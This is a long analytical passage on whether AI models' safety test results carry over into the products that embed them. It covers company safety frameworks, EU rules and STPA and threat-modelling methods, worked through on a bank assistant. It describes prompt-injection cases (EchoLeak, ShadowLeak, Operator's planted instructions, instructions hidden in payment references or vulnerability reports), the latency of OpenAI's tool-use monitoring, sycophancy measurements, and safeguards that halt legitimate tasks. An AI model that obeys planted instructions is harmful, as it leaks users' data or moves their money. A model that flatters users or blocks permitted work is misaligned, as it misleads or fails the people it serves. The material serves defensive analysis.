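Another large experiment found smaller effects. Gringras ran 60,112 tests on six models, both directly and through three kinds of scaffold (software that organises a model's work). Two scaffolds, one that alternates reasoning with actions and one that uses several copies of the model, each lowered measured safety by only 0.8 percentage points on average. The third, which splits a question into parts and merges the answers, lowered it by 7.3 points.

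The averages hide large differences between models. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, the third scaffold made Claude Opus 4.6 worse by 16.8 points and Llama 4 better by 18.8. Many of the tests were multiple-choice, and Gringras traces much of the scaffold's effect to the loss of the answer options when it split up the questions.

Gringras's results are compatible with the more dramatic ones, because his scaffolds reorganised the work but gave the models no private records and no pressure to act badly. A product probably changes a model's safety most when it adds new material, new powers or new instructions.

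#### Differences that come from scoring

Some apparent effects of a product come from how it is tested. Gringras found that asking the same questions in an open format instead of as multiple choice shifted results by about 5 to 20 points, though the change also required a different way of scoring. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compared 12 versions of the instructions given to a model that grades other models' answers. DeepSeek V3's measured rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the version, and simple rewording accounted for most of the variation across models.

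A company that compares its own product test with the developer's published score may conclude that the product is more dangerous than the model when its test was only scored more strictly. To avoid this, it can run the model alone and the finished product on the same questions and score both the same way.

### From a test result to a decision

*The Illusion of Evaluation* (Palia, Gully and Brooks, 2026) sets out the conditions that must be met before a test can justify a decision about a product. It is a position paper by three Microsoft employees, based on professional experience and twelve imagined products, so it contains no measurements of how often test results fail to carry over.

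They describe a chain from a product risk to a test, the evidence it produces, a claim and a decision. Each link needs its own argument. For example, the makers of an assistant that handles refunds for a shop have to identify the risk that a thief gets a refund on somebody else's account, which a general list of AI dangers may omit. The test then has to be realistic. If the simulated payment system lacks the real one's access checks, the results are weak evidence of what would happen in the shop.

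A shop's assistant may write that it has issued a refund when it hasn't, so testers need to check the shop's accounts to see what actually happened, and also check whether the customer was entitled to the money. Testers who search hard for failures can prove that a failure is possible, but the rate at which they find failures is not an estimate of how often ordinary customers will encounter them. The evidence needed also depends on the decision, because one serious failure is enough reason to repair the assistant, but a test that finds no failures may be far too little to justify a launch.

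The paper's most useful distinction is between a model's risk and the evidence about it. A product can inherit a model's tendency to obey planted instructions, but the rate may differ from the one the developer measured. Access controls may stop the failure from doing harm, or new permissions may make it much worse. Other risks, such as an unauthorised refund, exist only because of the product, and the developer's tests never measured them. When the product differs materially from what the developer tested, Palia and colleagues give the company four options: explain why the difference doesn't matter, retest the changed parts, limit the claim to the original set-up, or treat the claim as unsupported.

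### A rule for reusing results

A company can reuse a result if nothing it has changed could plausibly affect it. To apply this rule, it lists every difference between the set-up that the developer tested and the product, including documents, instructions, tools, filters and users. It then goes through the developer's results one by one:

| Treatment | Kind of result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse | Evidence that the model can do something dangerous | The ability comes with the model |
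| Reuse | Known types of failure, as a list of things to look for | They suggest where the product may fail, but not how often |
| Reuse with caution | Rankings of models, to rule out the worst | Most models keep their place, but some do not |
| Repeat | Rates of error, refusal and successful attack | Documents, instructions and tools can change them |
| Repeat | Evidence that the model cannot do something | The product may add tools, data or training |
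| Repeat | Tests of filters and classifiers | They may be missing or work differently in the product |
| Test only in the product | Who uses the feature, how many check its output, what it can open or change, where its output goes and whom it can harm | The model alone has none of these |

If tests show that the model behind a reply-drafting tool tends to understate urgency, a hospital that buys the tool can treat that result as a warning. The hospital should measure again how often this happens with its own charts and instructions. It also needs to find out how many bad drafts its clinicians miss, which the developer could not have measured.

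A product can look safer than it is if testers only reuse the attacks the model's developer ran. An and colleagues found that prompts designed to break a model's safeguards stopped working once the model had documents to read. Testers therefore have to design new attacks for the product.

Repeating a small part of a test can be enough to reveal a large change. Adding documents raised Llama 3 8B's rate of unsafe answers from 0.3% to 9.2%. At those rates, a trial with 100 similar questions would produce about nine unsafe answers with documents and most likely none without. A trial that small would miss a rise from 0.3% to 0.7%, which takes thousands of questions to detect and could still matter in a product with a billion users.

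## How AI companies' safety frameworks treat integration and standalone release

A developer may have promised to repeat some of a model's tests when the model goes into a new product. Many leading developers publish a *safety framework*, a set of rules on which severe risks they assess, when they assess them and what safeguards must follow. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of these frameworks. The first common element it lists is the capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk without new safeguards.

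The frameworks cover *frontier models*, the most capable models of their time. They are much more specific about whether such a model could help somebody make a biological weapon than about what changes when a company moves the model from a chatbot into an email program.

### What each framework assesses

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) lists an unusually wide range of assessment triggers. It applies to new frontier models and to existing models when the conditions of their deployment change, for example through "significant new features". In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Three months later, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company announced that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems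 OpenAI was building.

Google's safety framework focuses on models. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind committed to assessing the risks of "the first external deployment of a new frontier AI model", and of later versions if they were more capable. The current version, *Frontier Safety Framework* 3.1 (Google DeepMind, 2026), covers severe risks from "high-impact capabilities" and complements Google's other safety practices.

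Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) screens for highly capable models "without imposing requirements on less capable models", which fall under the company's general AI governance programme. Screening by capability makes sense for weapons, since a weak model cannot help much. But the EchoLeak attack on Copilot required only that the model have access to the employee's files and follow instructions in an email, not that it have any dangerous ability.

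Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* covers "frontier models developed by Amazon", which, read literally, excludes other developers' models used in Amazon products. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* sets its thresholds by how much a model would help someone carry out particular catastrophic threats. Meta published the framework in April 2026 with a safety report on its model Muse Spark, according to Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).

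Anthropic has moved away from assessing one model at a time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, explains that early versions of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy defined capability levels, attached safeguards to each, and promised a pause if the company could not put them in place. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced much of this with Risk Reports, which it undertook to publish every three to six months (Anthropic, 2026). The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, sets rules for the reports' scope, timing and external review. A regular report could take account of new ways people use a model, even when no launch has prompted a new assessment.

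In its framework of 31 December 2025, xAI (2025) wrote that its safety strategy "focuses on individual model behaviors". The surge in sexualised images from Grok's account on X began the same day. In the version that took effect in June 2026, xAI (2026) writes that it is difficult to anticipate everything the public might do with a model, given the growing range of applications. This is a fair point about a model that thousands of outside developers can use, but it does little to excuse what happened on X, which xAI already owned.

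| Framework | What the company assesses | Harms covered | What it leaves to other rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | New frontier models, large gains in capability, major changes in deployment | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that speeds up AI research | Persuasion and less severe harms |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Its models, in regular Risk Reports | Catastrophic risks | Harms short of catastrophe |
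| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | New frontier models and more capable versions (wording of version 3.0) | Severe risks from high-impact capabilities | Other harms from its models and products |
| Microsoft (February 2026) | Highly capable models | Severe risks from those models | Less capable models |
| Meta, version 2 (April 2026) | Frontier models, against specific threats | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Other kinds of harm |
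| Amazon | Frontier models that Amazon developed | Weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research | Other developers' models |
| xAI (June 2026) | Individual model behaviours (wording of the 2025 version) | Significant risks, such as bioterrorism and rogue AI | X's own risks, which X assesses under platform law |

The harms in Amazon's row come from *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, by Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, which applies the framework to a single model. Amazon describes itself as both a developer and a deployer of AI in its answers for the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, but those answers also focus on its Nova models.

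### When a new feature counts

OpenAI's framework applies to a new feature only if the feature makes an existing report on the model's capabilities or safeguards "no longer reasonably applicable". There must also be a plausible chance that the deployment reaches a capability threshold whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed. If it is unclear whether the framework applies, a group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group decides.

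Giving a model the ability to order laboratory supplies and operate equipment could easily trigger a new assessment under OpenAI's framework, because one of its thresholds is a model that can complete the whole process of making a biological threat when connected to tools. Letting the same model read users' email probably would not, although it is much more likely to harm an ordinary user. Researchers showed with ShadowLeak that a stranger could steal a user's correspondence this way, but that has little to do with any of the thresholds.

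OpenAI tracks an area of capability only if the risk is:

1. plausible, with an identifiable path to harm;
2. measurable, through tests of the capability;
3. severe, meaning that thousands of people would die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage would reach hundreds of billions of dollars;
4. new, so that nobody could cause the same harm at that scale or cost with older tools, such as those of 2021;
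5. immediate or impossible to remedy.

Grok's sexualised images would meet several of these criteria. It was obvious how a request led to a picture, and researchers could count the results. Fake nude pictures existed before, but not at this scale and price, and no one can take back a picture that strangers have saved. But the third criterion would exclude the images, because they did not kill or gravely injure thousands of people in OpenAI's sense.

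A host product's reach complicates that criterion. In an invented example, a health feature gravely injures one in every million users each year. That would mean about one injury every ten years among 100,000 users, but 2,000 a year among 2 billion, which is severe by OpenAI's definition. The feature would still probably fall outside the framework, because people could already get bad health advice in 2021 and the company could withdraw the feature once it noticed the problem.

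A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, sets a much lower threshold. OpenAI published it in May 2026 to meet its duties under Californian and EU law. Its definition of severe harm includes more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. But 2,000 injuries in 2,000 different homes are not a single incident, so this definition would not cover the health feature either. Both definitions fit sudden, large-scale harm better than small harms that accumulate over time, and most of the harm that host products cause accumulates this way.

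### Tools, access and users' trust

OpenAI considers what surrounds a model when it measures dangerous capabilities. It tests the model with the best available supporting software, at the highest settings, and in a version that hardly ever refuses. It still treats the result as a minimum, because someone may later find a way to make the model do more. For the risks the framework covers, this addresses part of the problem from the last section, where a finding that a model cannot do something might no longer hold once a product adds tools.

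OpenAI considers permissions when it chooses safeguards. It may argue, for instance, that a model cannot cause a certain harm because the system gives it no way to act. It may also point to "trust-based access", which limits a capability to people who OpenAI believes will not misuse it. OpenAI's criteria do not include users' trust in a product, which makes them less likely to check its answers. Its examples of changes that call for a new assessment do not include a larger or younger audience.

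OpenAI has also started to vary its monitoring with a model's access to tools. According to Constantin, it has monitored all use of its model Astra with tools since 7 August 2026. The monitoring uses about 20% more computing power and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. That may be quick enough to stop an AI agent in the middle of a long attack on another company, but it would be far too slow for a case like EchoLeak, where the data would leak as soon as the answer appeared on the screen.

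#### Persuasion

Users' trust would matter most for persuasion, which OpenAI removed from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The company said that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the challenges needed systemic or societal solutions. It chose to address persuasion through its rules on model behaviour and its investigations of misuse instead.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*) accepts that society has to respond to persuasive AI, but does not think this excuses OpenAI from assessing it. He points out that in the framework's first version, the highest level of risk was a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. He also asked OpenAI's model o3 about the change and got a recommendation to restore persuasion, at least as a subject for research.

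OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework again includes harmful manipulation, as one of four risk areas. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and has not set working risk levels for this area, though it has for the other three. It thinks that monitoring after release and other system-level measures may work better than "model evaluations before deployment". If people's trust in a product affects how easily it can persuade them, OpenAI is right to doubt tests of the model alone. But that is also a reason to test the finished product with users before release, which falls between the two options OpenAI compares.

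### Product reviews at Microsoft, Google and Meta

Separate product reviews cover most of the harms in the five cases. The 2022 version of Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, its internal rulebook, required teams to write an impact assessment early in a project, covering the system's intended uses, the people it could affect and the ways it could harm them. Teams had to update the assessment at least once a year, whenever they added an intended use, and before each new stage of release. A new intended use is a far better reason to review a generative feature again than a gain in capability. A team that used a model to summarise meetings and then wanted to let it send emails would have to update the assessment even if the model had not changed.

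Microsoft has since reorganised the standard, which its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes as "re-engineered". According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Microsoft tightens AI governance as agentic risks rise*, it now has separate parts for models, platform services and applications. The online version of Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* says that a central team checks before release that product teams have dealt with the risks. Microsoft has also added threat modelling methods for AI agents.

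Dividing the rules this way should save work, since fifty applications can rely on one assessment of the model they share. But each team may check only its own part, leaving nobody to check how the parts behave together. The EchoLeak attack used both Copilot and Teams, each of which might have passed its own review.

Google (2026) also looks for risks in both its models and its products. Its content policies cover child safety, sexual content, dangerous content and medical information, so they are much broader than the Frontier Safety Framework. *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026) describes this work as how Google applies its AI principles to products and research. Ordinary factual errors, such as those in AI Overviews, can still fall outside such policies.

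#### Meta's automated reviews

Meta's plan to automate product reviews depends on sorting changes correctly by risk. For years, human reviewers checked whether new features on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp could violate privacy, harm minors or spread harmful content. In May 2025 NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these reviews. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine new and complex issues. But the documents showed that the company was also considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

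There is a good case for automating some of this. It would leave human reviewers less occupied with minor changes, such as button colours, and give them more time for products such as a chatbot that talks to children. Software can also apply the same rules to every form. The weak point is the questionnaire, because the software has only the product team's answers to work with, and a team will not report a risk it has not noticed.

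Grok's photo editing would have been hard for such a system to catch because it looked like a small addition to an existing tool. The form would have to include questions about the combination: whether the feature can use material from people other than the user, whether the result is public, and whether either answer has changed since the last full review. A "yes" to any of these could send the feature to a human reviewer, even if the team considers the change minor.

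### System cards for products

A *system card* is a developer's report on the tests and safeguards behind a release. Most system cards cover models, but some cover products, and those are the closest thing to a public assessment of integration.

In January 2025, OpenAI published a system card for Operator, an agent that used a web browser for its user. OpenAI tested it for risks that a model on its own hardly has, such as buying the wrong thing or obeying instructions planted in a web page. Across 31 test scenarios, planted instructions worked 62% of the time on a version without safeguards and 23% of the time on the final version. OpenAI also added a separate monitor to catch attacks that got through. A framework concerned only with weapons and large cyberattacks would not have required any of these figures.

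OpenAI documented a more recent product by adding to a model's card. It released the model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and on 29 September it added an appendix about "dots", which OpenAI (2026) describes as "always-on agents built to handle everything". The agents run on Astra and use abilities that OpenAI already had. An appendix is a sensible format because readers can see which evidence comes from the model and which from the product. The risk is that a product team may assume the main card already covers most questions. An always-on agent will process far more untrusted text than a chatbot that runs on the same model but waits for its user.

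### One model, two sets of safeguards

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names, according to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The company had already released a safer version of Mythos in June, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), and an Anthropic manager called that release "deliberately more conservative".

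The two releases need different assessments, although the model's abilities are the same in both:

| Question | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| What can the model do? | The same evidence applies | The same evidence applies |
| Who can use it? | Anyone | Organisations that Anthropic has accepted |
| What mainly prevents misuse? | Safeguards that have to withstand attacks by strangers | Checks on applicants and on how they use the model |
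| What could go wrong? | Users get around the safeguards, or the safeguards block legitimate work | An employee misuses the access, or a thief steals it |

OpenAI made a similar distinction with Astra. It announced that it would make the model available soon, but would first limit its most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers. A programme called Daybreak Blue would then extend access for defensive work.

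In both cases, the company varied its safeguards according to who would use the model and for what. Companies that add a model to an existing product need to reason this way too, but Anthropic and OpenAI did so only for a narrow set of dangers. Snap could not use either company's distinctions to judge whether a model was suitable for teenagers, and a hospital could not use them to estimate how often its nurses would miss a mistake.

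Building a restricted model into another product could also undermine the checks on who can use it. For example, a security company might get access to Mythos and use it in an assistant that reads reports of software flaws from the public. Anthropic would have vetted the company, but not the people who send the reports. One of them might hide instructions in a report, a technique called indirect prompt injection, and get the assistant to use abilities that the sender could not have obtained by applying for access. A supplier that grants special access should therefore ask where the product's text comes from, as well as who will log in.

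### When another company embeds the model

AI developers' safety frameworks mostly cover the developers' own models and releases. A company that builds another company's model into its product has to assess the remaining risks itself. Snap did this when UK law made it responsible for the data protection risks of using OpenAI's model.

AI suppliers influence these products through their terms of use. Anthropic's 2025 usage policy requires a qualified professional to review advice in fields such as healthcare and law before it reaches a consumer, and requires the company offering the product to disclose that it used AI. OpenAI's 2025 policy prohibits individual medical or legal advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional.

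Such a rule makes someone responsible, but it does not guarantee that they catch errors. The doctors in Biro's experiment would have satisfied it even though they missed most of the planted errors. A stronger condition would require the host to measure how many errors its reviewers find and share the result with the supplier. Otherwise the supplier would struggle to check compliance, because it may see the requests sent to its model but not what a nurse does with the draft.

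The supplier's safeguards can also work differently in another company's product. OpenAI warned that its protections for Astra might mistake legitimate work for an attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A user of ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool Codex may be able to review the action, but a task run through the programming interface stops. This gives the host product a new way to fail. For example, if an assistant stops halfway through moving a clinic's appointments from one calendar to another, some appointments could be missing from both.

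Before launch, the host therefore needs answers from its supplier that a published framework will not contain:

- Which version of the model did the supplier test, and with which filters?
- Do the same filters run when the model answers through the programming interface?
- How much warning will the supplier give before it changes the model or its filters?
- What happens to a task when a safeguard interrupts it?
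- Whom should the host tell about a serious failure, and will the supplier pass on failures that other customers report?

The last question matters because each host sees only its own incidents. If ten hospitals each find one drafted reply that understates an emergency, each may dismiss it as chance. The supplier could recognise a pattern, but only if the hospitals report their cases.

### The EU's rules on models inside products

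The EU's AI Act distinguishes models from *AI systems*, the products that use them. It requires the developer of a *general-purpose model*, which can perform many different tasks, to document the model for companies that want to integrate it. These companies need to understand the model's abilities and limits well enough to meet their own obligations. The Act calls such a company a *downstream provider*, even if it made the model itself, so Google is both developer and downstream provider when it uses Gemini in Search.

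A host does not become the developer of a model just by building it into a product. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a company that trains a model further as a developer in its own right if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Snap's instructions and filters would fall far below that threshold. So would connecting a model to an inbox, although this can change the risk more than a great deal of extra training.

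Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also assess and reduce *systemic risks*, which the Act links to high-impact capabilities. A model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission can also designate other models, using criteria that include the number of registered users. A model's reach can therefore bring it under the stricter rules, whereas reach has no such effect under OpenAI's list of triggers.

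#### The Code of Practice

A voluntary Code of Practice describes how developers can meet these duties. Its safety chapter lists four risks that developers must always consider: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses the same four. xAI signed only the safety chapter in 2025, and Meta declined to sign the Code, but both must still obey the Act.

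Under the Code, developers should consider a model's access to tools, how much people supervise it, how the company distributes it and how many people use it, as well as its abilities. They also have to update their report on a model if something undermines their reasons for accepting its risks, such as new tools or a materially different kind of integration. Similarly, OpenAI writes that it records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification "may no longer hold". A developer could include "a customer gives the model access to private messages" among those conditions. But it would still be looking for one of the four large risks, so it wouldn't be checking for harms such as a teenager telling a chatbot too much.

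The Code also allocates responsibility for risk within the developer's company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret this part, lists four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The same division could be useful for a host product. One person should own the risk of the email assistant as a whole, and another should check that the owner has dealt with it. However, the Code does not divide these responsibilities between the developer and its customers.

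#### Models in very large platforms

The introductory text of the AI Act places models built into very large platforms and search engines under the DSA's risk rules. The corresponding duties in the AI Act should then be presumed fulfilled, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. This spares a company from assessing the same risk twice.

The presumption works well only if the platform assesses the model. X's published DSA reports up to 2025 did not mention Grok as a risk. If X and xAI could each rely on the other's assessment, the combination that caused the harm might be missing from both. A regulator could prevent this by applying the presumption only after the company shows where its DSA assessment covers the model. The Commission would have good grounds to ask for this, because the introductory text of an EU law helps with interpretation but does not create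 duties or exemptions by itself.

### Whether harms fall between the two processes

Companies can defend narrow frameworks on practical grounds. A model's dangerous abilities go with it into every product, so it makes sense to test them thoroughly once. OpenAI expects most deployments to need few new safeguards because it can reuse those from earlier ones. It also says it set a high bar for severity so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. If the committee reviewing those risks also had to consider every misleading summary, it would have less time for bioweapons, and it would probably know less about summaries than the product team does.

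Critics doubt that the frameworks are strict enough even within their narrow scope. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, finds that the frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority to decide. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in a newsletter on frontier risk, welcomes the new version's higher security standard but objects that Google still relies on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, it dropped a promise not to release models above "medium" risk, and Fortune (2025) reported that experts disagreed about the changes.

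OpenAI's experience with Astra supports the critics. In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the highest capability level, "Critical". In August 2026, while still rewriting the framework, it concluded that Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity. Product teams can hardly assume that they will learn of other risks from the framework in time if a company can fall behind on the risks it watches most closely.

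The objection that matters more for host products is that some harms are too small for the framework and too unfamiliar for the product team. The five cases give this only partial support, because in each of them some other process or check already covered the harm:

| Harm | Who was supposed to catch it | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers misunderstand My AI | Snap, in its DPIA | The assessment was inadequate until months after launch |
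| AI Overviews give absurd advice | Google, in its tests before launch | Samples of typical queries missed rare ones |
| A stranger steals files through Copilot | Microsoft, through several layers of protection | Researchers got past every layer |
| A drafted reply misses an emergency | The clinician who approves it | Doctors in an experiment missed most planted errors |
| Grok undresses people in photos | X, under EU and UK platform law | X's published reports had not covered Grok |

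So the second process covered these harms but failed to catch them. Adding teenagers' privacy or wrong medical answers to the frontier frameworks would probably not have fixed this, because the people who run those frameworks lack the product team's knowledge of users and data. It could have made things worse if product teams had concluded that someone else was now responsible.

Grok comes closest to a real gap between what the developer and the platform each covered. The developer focused on the model's behaviour and the platform on what users uploaded, but the pictures came from the connection between the two. Both businesses had the same owner, so one person with authority over both could have closed the gap. That is harder when the model and the product belong to different companies linked by a contract.

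Another weakness of the product reviews is that outsiders can rarely examine them. Anyone can read OpenAI's thresholds and argue about whether a model has crossed them, as Mowshowitz and others did within days. Microsoft's impact assessments and Meta's questionnaires are mostly internal, even though they cover the harms users are most likely to encounter. The public knows why Snap's first four assessments failed only because the ICO demanded copies and published its decision.

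## Analysing the combined design before launch

To catch such harms, a product team needs to look for risks in how the model and the product connect. Several methods let it do this on paper, before anyone uses the feature. The main ones come from aerospace engineering, software security and the nuclear industry.

### Accidents in which no part failed

Car ferries in Washington state once came to a standstill because nobody could drive the rental cars off them. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off, as a car parked on a ferry does. No part of the car had failed, because the device worked as its designers intended (Leveson and Thomas, 2018, *STPA Handbook*).

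Engineers traditionally divide a system into parts, estimate how often each part fails and combine the results. This works if the parts behave the same way together as they do alone. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argued that accidents in systems full of software often come from interactions between parts that all meet their specifications. *System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) is a method for finding such interactions in a design. It treats safety as a matter of control, where people and machines give commands and receive feedback, and a command that is wrong for the situation can lead to an accident.

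### STPA step by step on a bank's app

Suppose a bank has an app that shows transactions and makes payments. The bank adds an assistant, built on another company's model, that explains transactions in plain language and can start payments. The customer approves each payment with a tap.

The team first lists the losses it wants to prevent: a customer loses money, a bill goes unpaid, or somebody else learns about a customer's finances. It then lists the hazards, which are states of the whole system that could lead to a loss if circumstances are bad enough:

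| Hazard | Possible loss |
|---|---|
| A payment that the customer did not intend leaves the account | Money |
| A payment that the customer intended does not leave in time | Unpaid bill |
| The app gives the customer a false picture of the account | Money, unpaid bill |
| Account information reaches somebody with no right to it | Privacy |

"The model makes something up" is a cause, so it does not belong in this list. Leveson and Thomas leave causes until later so that analysts don't fix on an obvious one and overlook the rest.

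Next, the team draws a control diagram, with arrows for commands and feedback. The same information fits in a table:

| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Product team | Sets the assistant's instructions and payment limits | Complaints, records of conversations |
| Customer | Requests payments, approves or rejects them | The assistant's answers, the approval screen |
| Assistant | Starts payments, sets up and ends regular payments | The customer's messages, a list of completed transactions |
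| Payment system | Sends, holds or refuses payments | The balance, the customer's approval, fraud checks |

The team goes through each command and asks when it could be unsafe. STPA has four standard types of *unsafe control action*. For the assistant's payment commands, they might include:

| Type | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not giving the command | The assistant tells the customer it will pay a bill but doesn't start the payment | Late or missing payment |
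| Giving the command | It starts a payment while an identical one is on hold | Unintended payment |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | It pays the rent before moving money from savings to cover it | Late or missing payment |
| Stopping too soon or continuing too long | It keeps a weekly payment going after the end date the customer chose | Unintended payment |

Each example includes the circumstances that make the command dangerous, because nobody would include a command that was always dangerous in a design. Examples that the approval screen should catch are still included, because STPA considers the worst case, in which a safeguard may not work.

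#### How the customer pays twice

The team then looks for *loss scenarios*, which explain how an unsafe command could come about. Take the payment that duplicates one on hold.

On Monday a customer pays her plumber £600, and the bank holds the payment for a routine fraud check. On Tuesday the plumber asks for his money, so the customer types to the bank's AI assistant, "Has the plumber been paid? If not, pay him." The assistant checks the list of completed transactions, finds no payment to the plumber and starts one. The customer sees the right name and the right amount, so she approves it. An hour later the bank releases the first payment. The plumber now has £1,200, and she gets the extra £600 back only if he returns it.

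Every part worked as specified. The model read the list accurately and did what the customer asked. The list contained only completed transactions, as its designers intended, and the payment system sent what the customer had approved. But in the old app she would have had to open the payments screen, which showed held payments at the top. The assistant bypasses that screen, which nobody had recorded as a protection against paying twice.

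Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, sorts scenarios into four classes, which help a team look beyond the first explanation it thinks of. Here they might suggest:

| Where the problem lies | How the plumber gets paid twice |
|---|---|
| The assistant's decision | The list includes the held payment, but the model overlooks it |
| The assistant's feedback | The list leaves out held payments |
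| The path of the command | The app loses the confirmation of a payment and sends the command again |
| The payment system | The customer cancels the held payment and pays again, but the system sends both |

Tests of the model alone could reveal only the first of these. The team turns all four into safety requirements:

- The payment system must compare each new payment with completed and held ones, and stop a likely duplicate until the customer has seen both.
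- Each payment command must carry a unique number, so that the system never carries it out twice.
- The payment system must confirm that a held payment is cancelled before it sends a replacement.
- The assistant must check held payments before it tells a customer that somebody has not been paid.

Ordinary software can enforce the first three whatever the model does. The fourth depends on the model, so the bank should not rely on it to protect anyone's money.

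### Turning requirements into rules

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to a calendar assistant that resolves clashes between appointments. In its example, a user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting. With no attacker involved, the assistant moves the meeting and mentions the treatment in its email to the user's colleagues.

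The researchers started with what people value, such as the user's privacy and the colleagues' need for prompt notice, and worked out how the assistant could harm each. They then wrote rules precise enough for a computer to check. An email must leave out anything private to people other than its recipient, and after each change to an event, the assistant must send one email to every participant. Software outside the model would check each action before it happened, then block it, allow it, require a further action or ask the user.

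The researchers tested the rules in a mathematical model of the assistant. Without the rules, the analysis quickly found sequences of actions that leaked private data. With the rules, it found none up to the length it searched, and the assistant could still reschedule meetings. This is good evidence that the rules are consistent and strict enough, but the researchers had not yet built the software that would apply them to a real assistant. The guarantee also depends on correct labels, because the rules would allow the email to be sent if the calendar labelled the medical appointment as public.

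*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) recommends a similar division for any AI system that takes actions. The model proposes actions and separate software authorises them. Low-risk actions can be automatic, medium-risk ones need approval from a person who is shown the evidence, and high-risk ones need verification through an independent channel. The bank's customer approved the second payment, but the approval screen didn't show her the evidence she needed.

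### What STPA finds that an older method misses

Leveson and Thomas write that, in comparisons with older methods, STPA has found every scenario those methods found and many more, at much lower cost. But they developed STPA, and for details they refer readers to presentations at MIT workshops on the method.

*Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) includes a small comparison of STPA and *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) on a tool that generates images for artists. In FMEA, analysts list how each step could fail and score each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. For the step of building the image model into a product with filters, FMEA produced 14 possible failures and STPA produced 16 unsafe control actions.

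The two methods differed more in the kind of problem they revealed than in the number. When the researchers analysed how a company prepares training data, they found faulty filters with both methods, such as one that removes new English words because it doesn't recognise them. They found problems between teams only with STPA. For example, the staff responsible for ethical risks might send their filtering requirements to the product team too late. The same could easily happen at the bank if its fraud specialists saw the assistant's design only after the product team had finished it.

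This comparison can't show which method is better. One researcher led all the analyses, so what she learned from one could have helped her with another. Also, nobody had a complete list of the product's real hazards to score the results against.

In a later paper, *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to a warning system for infections in premature babies, an insulin controller and image generators. They concluded that the steps work for AI but need adjusting. For example, people disagree about which generated pictures are harmful in a way that they don't about aeroplane crashes, so the analysts have to settle whose losses count before they start.

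### Threat modelling of the same app

STPA can cover attacks, but security teams usually begin with the attacker. They draw a *data flow diagram*, which shows the people and outside systems involved, the programs, the stored data and everything that passes between them. For the bank's app, the team would mark three places where text from outsiders enters:

- the reference that a payer writes on a payment;
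- the name under which a shop appears in the list of transactions;
- any invoice that the customer uploads.

In the old app, payment references and shop names were only text displayed on a screen. Now that the assistant reads them, a thief can send the customer a penny with an instruction to the assistant in the reference. References are short, but the thief could spread the instruction over several payments.

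The team then applies STRIDE, a checklist from Microsoft whose name comes from the initials of six kinds of threat:

| Threat | Example in the bank's app |
|---|---|
| Spoofing (posing as somebody else) | An invoice carries the plumber's name and a thief's account number |
| Tampering (altering data) | A thief changes the account number of a saved payee |
| Repudiation (denying an action) | A customer disputes a payment, and the bank can't show whether she or the assistant chose the payee |
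| Information disclosure | The assistant writes the customer's balance in the reference of an outgoing payment |
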